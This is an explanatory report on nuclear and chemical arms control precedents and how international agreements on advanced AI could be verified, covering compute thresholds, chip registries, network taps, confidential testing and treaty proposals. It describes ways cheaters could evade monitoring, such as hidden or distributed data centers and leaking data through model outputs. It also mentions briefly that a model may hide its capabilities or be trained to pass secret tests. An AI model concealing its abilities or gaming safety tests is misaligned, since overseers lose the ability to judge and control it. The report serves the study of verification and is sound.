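The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, many of them carried on trucks that were hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into America's most sensitive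 weapons factories.

The final treaty was narrower, allowing each side to permanently station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in the Urals, because the plant still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted one. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

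The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. During the treaty's first three years, 129 American inspection teams took part in the eliminations, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, and the treaty later failed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had combined two kinds of legal test. It fired the missile a long distance from a fixed launcher, which was allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and a shorter distance from a mobile one. Five years of complaints, talks and threats did not bring Russia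 back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. President Trump also objected that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The INF dispute partly supports this. The United States detected the violation but had no good response short of leaving the treaty.

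New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. These details come from the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. By 2020 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about their forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

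The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, saying it couldn't let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The war had made the visits seem more dangerous to Russia, though the method of counting covered warheads hadn't failed.

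The Open Skies Treaty was meant to build confidence without limiting weapons. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air, and the Soviet Union rejected this as spying. The treaty that took effect in 2002 reduced the risk of spying by limiting how sharp the photographs could be, putting officials from the country being photographed on board, and letting every member buy the pictures. Members flew more than 1,500 missions. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted some flights and used others to study American infrastructure, and Russia left a year later.

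### Treaties with international inspectors

An international body could in theory avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. But both sides must trust it to report honestly and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq shows why that trust is hard to establish.

The first attempt at nuclear arms control was also the most ambitious. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect every country. No state would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. It was secretly building its own bomb, and under Baruch's plan it would have had to stop and admit inspectors while the United States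 still had a monopoly. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, promised the other members help with civilian nuclear power, and required those members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. The agency uses accounting records, seals, cameras and site visits, and aims to notice within about a month if enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb goes missing. The treaty has 191 members, and most have never tried to build a bomb.

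Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally saw only the material and places that a government declared. Iraq hid its enrichment work from them, some of it in buildings at the same complex they visited. A 1997 agreement gave the IAEA wider access to undeclared places, but only in countries that accept the agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most encouraging precedent for a technology that companies use every day. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants under rules that chemical companies helped work out, and owners may cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets. By 2023 members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 metric tons. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and no member has ever demanded the surprise inspection that the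 convention allows when a member suspects cheating. Most governments probably complied partly because they had little use for chemical weapons, which won't be true of advanced AI.

### Arms control in December 2026

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving American and Russian nuclear forces without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. The United States did not respond to a Russian proposal to keep observing the limits for another year. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). China has little reason to join, since it has slightly more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

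In May 2026, the five-yearly NPT review ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, though the treaty remains in force. The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran refused, objecting that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the five recognized nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons was also removed.

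On November 19 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, but Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two cut their arsenals first, as Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

Perry World House doubts that treaties designed for two superpowers can be adapted for three. An analysis in War on the Rocks concludes that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. A book by Vaynman argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can open the way to an agreement. The INF talks made progress after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

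### Would an AI agreement meet the same conditions?

The agreements that held for a long time had most of the features below, though none is strictly necessary. The NPT, for example, is very unequal, but it offered weaker states other benefits.

| Condition | Arms control | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can count what the agreement limits | They could count battleships and silos, but not germs | They can count data centers and perhaps chips, but not copies of a model |
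| The main rivals are roughly equal | The superpowers were in 1972, but not in 1946 | The best American and Chinese models are about three months apart, but the United States and its partners control the supply of the best chips |
| A violation does tolerable damage | A few hidden warheads matter little next to 1,550 | One secret project could matter enormously if it led to dominance |
| Rivals find out in time to respond | A battleship took years to build | A developer can switch existing chips to forbidden research without building anything |

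The United States and China are closer to equal in AI than in nuclear weapons, which makes AI talks easier in that respect. China has about a tenth as many warheads as the United States, but its AI models are nearly equal. Still, equal limits on chips would favor whichever country uses them better, and limits at present levels would preserve the American advantage in chips. The naval treaties similarly held Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain, and Japan eventually withdrew.

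The damage from a violation depends on what the agreement forbids. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a single hidden bomb changes less. By the same reasoning, a little cheating might be less dangerous between rivals who both keep powerful AI than between rivals who have given it up. But rivals who keep it would also keep the chips and expertise needed to cheat quickly, and automated research would let a cheater gain more from each undetected month. In the model, *m* and *M* would both be high, so inspectors would have to see a lot at a time when showing it would be most dangerous for each side.

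In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike and both are used throughout the economy. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but it is confined to a few specialized sites, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. They think an "IAEA for AI" would fail because inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Their argument builds on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which compares the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years.

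This is a serious objection to any agreement about what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas researchers have no accepted way to look inside an AI model and tell whether it will do harm. The objection is weaker against an agreement that limits a project's computing power. Inspectors counted warheads under New START without seeing one, and AI inspectors might be able to check a data center without seeing the model, if the technical means exist.

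Civilian ownership of AI data centers may make agreements and inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that inspections do a state less harm when private companies run the sites and the press already reports on them. Those conditions fit American data centers better than Chinese ones, and the argument weakens as armed forces move their work into commercial clouds. Perry World House adds that commercial AI developers already use partly public standards and tests, which governments could cite in an agreement more easily than they could cite a secret weapons program.

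Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also describes important similarities between nuclear and AI verification, since nuclear inspectors have long had to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and keep track of equipment with civilian uses. Baker expected states to accept less inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons because they considered AI less urgent, but thought this could change.

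Governments would still have to make companies comply, and companies have secrets to protect. A chemical manufacturer can cover a piece of equipment during an inspection and keep operating. If an AI developer's model weights leaked during an inspection, the company could lose a product it spent billions of dollars developing, and its government could lose its lead in AI.

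## Could rival states check each other's AI projects?

To trust an agreement on AI, a government would need to know how many AI chips its rival has and where they are, how large its training runs are, what its data centers are running, and whether its models passed the agreed tests. It would also have to find this out without learning so much else that the rival refuses to be inspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to cheat. A developer can lie about work it has declared, declare forbidden work honestly and hope the inspectors miss the violation, do undeclared work in a known data center, or do it in a hidden one. A cheater will choose whichever is hardest to catch, so a verification system needs good checks against all four.

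### How much hardware would a violation need?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California uses in SB 53. Assume that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The smallest forbidden run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs roughly 40 megawatts.

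These figures shrink as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations produces an equally capable model and takes only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts. The old limit would not prevent such a run, so the parties would have to lower it and look for smaller sites. A cheater could also do the original run with only about 7,900 chips by spreading it over a year.

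| Size of the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 405 megawatts | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | Probably, unless someone hides it |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | No |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them set a ceiling on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

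Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given AI ability forever. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new AI systems and prepare defenses before the same abilities spread. Limits on chip production could give them more time, but would have considerable drawbacks.

### Finding the chips

States can already use satellites to look for each other's data centers without permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably pick out data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, because a site of that size has large cooling equipment next to a fairly small building. A site that draws a tenth as much power has cooling units like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect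 smaller sites. But if a government is hiding data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is enough for the run in the example.

Electricity records could help inspectors find data centers, but only if the rival's power companies cooperated. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a data center, a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. A data center using 0.1 megawatts would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

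*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips instead of searching for the buildings that house them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A registry could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. China would have to open its own chip factories to the same checks.

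Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss roughly a million, enough to carry out more than thirty runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Governments would need a good count at the start of an agreement, since a registry of new chips wouldn't include old ones in a warehouse.

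Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this immediately if they gave inspectors access. A less intrusive method is to check each chip's location remotely. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If somebody extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place, so the method's security depends mostly on protecting the key. Existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough to stop a state from extracting them.

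### Checking what a data center is doing

The easiest thing to check in a data center is that the chips are off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when inspectors can't establish what a site is being used for. If the chips stay on, inspectors learn very little about the computation by walking among the servers, but if they read the code, they may learn the developer's most valuable secrets.

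Researchers hope to solve this with "compute accounting." The developer declares its large jobs, power meters and other sensors give an estimate of the total work the chips did, and inspectors check that the declared jobs add up to that total. A data center with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours available in 100 days. To rule out a run that needs 69 million chip-hours, inspectors must account for at least 71 percent of the total. If a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the run to 6.9 million, they must account for 97 percent. A developer could also split a forbidden run across several data centers, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

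A false declaration would defeat the accounting, so inspectors need to check that the declared jobs really took place. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a complete system, proposes the following steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes through a data center's cables and calculate a hash of it. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the data but no longer matches if anyone alters the data.
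2. The inspecting state receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting state chooses some of the hashes at random. The developer has to enter the matching data into a sealed computer system on its own premises.
4. The sealed system repeats the computation, compares the result with the record and reports only what both sides agreed it could report.

The developer can't invent a harmless record afterward, because it has already handed over the hashes. The inspectors also need surprisingly few samples. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they check *k* records, their chance of finding at least one false record is

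1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 random samples gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data center is. The chance falls to 27 percent if only one record in ten thousand is false.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, show how network taps could work between rivals who don't trust each other's electronics. Simple optical parts split the light in a cable, so each side can watch what the other's devices send. The developer can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are correct. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price. Taps inside the building are harder to install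 because far more data moves around there.

The edge design has two serious weaknesses. First, taps at the edge can't stop a developer from training a secret model inside the building. They are meant to keep the results from getting out, but this works only if guards and cameras make sure there is no other connection. Second, the developer could hide information in the ordinary answers its models send to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even when inspectors re-run the answers, a very large data center could leak about 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

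The leak exists because the same computation can give slightly different results each time, and inspectors have to tolerate the differences. Some developers now use software that gives the same result every time, which could stop most of the leak. But even a tiny leak might matter if AI is doing the research, since a short description of a better training method could be worth more than the model that discovered it.

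Inspectors would also have to deal with honest mistakes. According to the working draft, a full system would screen millions of jobs a day. If it wrongly flagged one job in a million, it would raise several false alarms every day, and a government that treated each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then investigating more closely, and only later imposing a temporary pause or a partial penalty. However, a cheater would try to make a violation look like a malfunction.

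### Building the checks into the chips

AI chips could keep records of their own work. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. An inspecting state could require that software to log every job. Baker and colleagues think it could be enough for secure boot to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, which means that an attacker can't disable it without leaving signs that random inspections would find.

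*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute (2025)* describes small circuits, repeated many times across a chip, that block its use without a valid license. The circuits would need only standard components, so factories could make them with existing methods. But whoever issued the licenses could switch off a large part of another country's economy. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

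Neither approach solves the problem that a hostile government might have tampered with the chip at the factory in a way nobody can see afterward. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available safeguards and found none sufficient alone. Nuclear inspectors have had the same trouble with much simpler electronics. According to the working draft, three decades of research on equipment that both sides could trust produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips. Replacing the world's AI chips would also be slow and very expensive, so the draft relies on devices that inspectors can add to existing data centers. The target is for these devices to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent.

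### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An agreement might allow powerful models if they pass safety tests. But the developer won't hand over its model, and the inspecting state may not want to reveal its test questions. Questions that test knowledge about biological weapons can themselves be dangerous, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

Confidential computing could let rival states check each other's AI projects without seeing each other's data. Both sides read the testing program in advance, then give their encrypted data to a chip that will run only that program. The chip reports the result and signs it. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and a nonprofit called OpenMined have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks companies could use the method widely today, but doubts that it would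 survive a determined attack by the United States or China, because its designers built it for business customers.

For checks that involve state secrets, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data center that the rivals would build and guard together. A developer would bring its data there, and hashes recorded earlier would prove that it was the right data. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, for example by comparing hashes of the weights.

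Even a perfectly secure test may fail to reveal a danger, because the chip can prove that a model gave certain answers but not that the questions were good enough. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is at an early stage, and a model may also hide what it can do.

The working draft, like Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes AI inspectors that report only a verdict. Inside the sealed system, they could examine far more material than people could. Newer AI inspectors could also recheck old records, so a cheater would have to fool programs that didn't exist yet. But each government would have to believe that nobody had rigged the inspector and that the developer couldn't deceive it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had a mild version of this problem when they used one of the models involved to read the evidence.

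### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology. Inspectors could ask engineers separately about the same project and compare their answers. Staff could also have a protected way to report violations, with a reward or an offer of safety abroad. Governments could set up both quickly and for little money compared with equipping thousands of servers.

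It is hard to know how well whistleblowing would work. A small, loyal team might keep a secret for years, and an employee who spoke out in an authoritarian country would risk far more than their career. Baker and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers from their own state, but a government determined to cheat would also try to identify them. Harack and colleagues regard such methods as useful support but doubt that an agreement could depend on them alone.

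Baker and colleagues propose a system with six layers: features built into chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews, and ordinary spying. If three layers each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would have a 94 percent chance. In practice, one trick could defeat several layers. For example, neither network taps nor power meters would help in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

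### What has anyone built?

The prototypes are small. The engineering company Amodo describes its pilot system for re-running jobs in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system uses network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Cankaya and colleagues only simulated the taps they designed, though other industries already use similar components.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what may be the most useful experiment. The startup is adding monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Over 18 months, the institute's security team will try to fake the chips' identity and power readings, smuggle data past the monitors and tamper with the hardware. Lucid won't see the plan of attack in advance, and the results will be published even if they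 are embarrassing.

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate a chip's work from its power use to within 10 percent. Even that accuracy wouldn't be enough for a treaty. In the data center with 100,000 chips, 10 percent of the work over 100 days is 24 million chip-hours. A cheater who could exploit the whole error would have enough for a third of the original forbidden run, or for more than three such runs after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

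Lucid itself says that its equipment is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review by Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms but not on physical security or on protecting the computers that re-run jobs. Nobody had begun attacking a re-computation system to find its weaknesses.

### The hardest cases

A developer could spread a forbidden run over many sites. Twenty-nine sites with 1,000 chips each would provide enough computing power for the run in the example, and each site would draw only about 1.4 megawatts. Slow connections between distant sites have traditionally made this inefficient, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will largely overcome the problem. Searching for buildings would then fail to find the run, and a registry would have to cover small sites too.

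Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the huge amounts of data that chips exchange while training a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

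This would do much less to stop developers from improving a model they already have. They can do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for such further training. At the speeds in the example, 128 chips would reach that limit in 23 days, and 29 chips, which fit in four ordinary servers, would reach it in 100 days.

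Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Inspectors would have to look at what the model was working on, as they would to enforce a ban on fully automated AI research. The records from network taps might show that a model had designed and run an experiment. They would be less helpful in showing whether a person was really in charge, because a researcher who approves every suggestion without reading it may leave almost the same record as one who considers each suggestion carefully.

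Armies and intelligence agencies will be the least willing to admit inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centers in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. They are more pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons, and expect only limited success even after five years of serious work.

An agreement could instead exempt a fixed number of military chips. With 2,000 chips, an army would need about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If training became ten times more efficient, it could train an equally capable model in less than five months. The parties would have to keep reducing the exemption while their armies found more uses for AI.

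### How long would a usable system take?

According to Fortune (2026), staff at leading AI companies wrote in a July 2026 letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." Estimates of how long it would take to build these tools range from a few months to many years, partly because the estimates refer to different things.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. Harack and colleagues say that developers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips, perhaps in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one kind of secure processor, fitted next to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test. They judged that most of the other methods they reviewed needed years of research.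 New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's data centers.

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a serious effort would take a few years to build a complete system for checking rules on computation in large data centers. Nine months later, Harack still expected a robust system to take that long. All these estimates assume that governments want the system and pay for it, and the shortest ones leave little time for skilled attackers to look for weaknesses. Nobody has published a successful defense of a full system against such attackers, so the longer estimates seem more realistic.

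If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, governments may have to choose an agreement they can check with existing methods. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off, or that a warehouse still contains the same number of chips as last month. An agreement that banned one kind of research but let the chips keep serving hospitals and businesses would also require inspectors to check what the chips are being used for, and the methods for doing that are the furthest from ready.

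## What international agreements on advanced AI have been proposed?

Proposals for international agreements on advanced AI range from a crisis hotline to a worldwide halt that could last for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty, proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development based on principles from the nuclear nonproliferation and chemical weapons treaties. At the time, many experts wanted international rules for AI, but few had tried to write them.

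*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting AI by risk and confining the riskiest permitted kind to a joint international laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a plan called "Off Switch and Halt" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Six months later, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026, an American and a Chinese scholar proposed rules for military AI, as The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on superintelligence.

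| Proposal | What it limits | Who joins first | Enforcement | What would end or loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (2024) | AI above a certain level of risk | A core group of countries | An international agency monitors members, and another body settles disputes | Safety measures good enough to lift a ban |
| Off Switch and Halt (May 2025) | Nothing at first, then all frontier AI development | Governments around the world | Control over specialized chips | Justified confidence that progress won't cause a catastrophe |
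| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | The United States and China | Inspections and sanctions, then disruption of the offender's project | Years of success in making AI follow human intentions, plus strong controls on misuse |
| US-Chinese military proposals (September 2026) | AI decisions about nuclear weapons and major cyberattacks | The United States and China | No penalties reported | No end date reported |
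| OpenAI's capability limits (November 2026) | How far AI may exceed human ability | Frontier developers | Left open | Better safeguards and greater human abilities |

### A halt that could last for decades

The Off Switch is the set of laws, institutions and equipment that would let governments stop dangerous AI work whenever they chose. The Halt would be a decision to use it. A government that doubts the danger could therefore help build the Off Switch and decide about a halt later. MIRI judges the risk of losing control of AI to be low under a halt, but high if the United States races to dominate AI or regulates AI companies only lightly. It judges the risk of locking in something harmful, such as a lasting global dictatorship, to be medium even under a halt.

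Under the plan's draft treaty, the United States and China would govern through an Executive Council that could later admit other powerful states. They would persuade most other countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and would pressure the rest. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

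Under the proposed agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A small group could therefore easily evade the approval rule, which applies from 10²² operations, but would struggle to evade the ban, which applies from 10²⁴.

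The ban would weaken as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency has historically tripled each year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

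Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI, ending the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. On the risk of abuse, they argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but want the treaty to allow for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are.

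MIRI judged in November 2025 that its proposed treaty would work technically if governments adopted it right away. But the treaty mostly restricts training. Once somebody has trained a model that can largely automate AI research, governments must also control how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspections. OpenAI's agents had not reached that point by October 2026, but they were getting closer, so the treaty suits current conditions less well than those of 2025.

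### A joint international project

Under the framework convention, countries would first agree on general aims and then add detailed protocols. The safety protocol would leave low-risk AI alone and require licenses for higher-risk AI. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want countries to promise, before anybody has earned the profits from AI, to share them, because such promises are easier to make and keep when made in advance.

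Sharing would reduce the temptation to race. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country gains nothing by racing if coming second is worth as much as winning, as it would be for members of a joint project who expected equal shares. But the members would have to believe they would get those shares. A country that left could take its knowledge with it and start racing from a much better position.

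Someone would also have to judge how risky a model was before anyone trained it, but developers can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. In the Intelligence Rising games, joint projects were rare and seldom lasted, which is also discouraging.

### More modest agreements

Several people in the industry prefer an international body that sets standards. In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the United States use its lead to create one that China could join, perhaps resembling the IAEA (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body for new models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). A body that only wrote standards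 would not have to let inspectors see secret algorithms, but it could not tell whether a rival was following the standards.

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made proposals for the US and China. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, and wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" in the same way. These proposals can also be compared with nuclear arms control, but none of the reported measures involves an inspection agency.

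Jiang also proposes a military hotline, because one side's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and the other side might mistake the response for an attack. The hotline would help only if officials answered it, and in February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. The Straits Times quotes the China scholar Carla Freeman as saying that Beijing may take days to agree on a response. These rules could make an accidental war less likely, but they would not limit what either country builds.

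According to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a RAND paper from 2026 recommends five lines of effort to keep future cooperation with China possible, on the premise that having this option serves American interests. The RAND paper does not propose an agreement. Preparing early makes sense because officials in RAND's European exercises found negotiations too slow once a crisis had begun.

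Supporters of US-China talks on AI disagree about how much to ask for. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, would begin with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, but also wants the US to discuss slowing AI development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the talks as an arms control negotiation. It says even agreed redlines on cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft are too much to expect in the next phase.

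### The debate over pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It asks for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Like MIRI's Off Switch, the letter seeks the ability to slow down without calling for a slowdown. It says that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

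The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't all want the same thing. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing the tools without waiting for the government, while OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI work.

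Amodei went further in September, proposing a three-stage plan for a coordinated slowdown, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported. Anthropic then published measurements of its own work to encourage other companies to do the same. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most popular internal platform, and safety received about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development.

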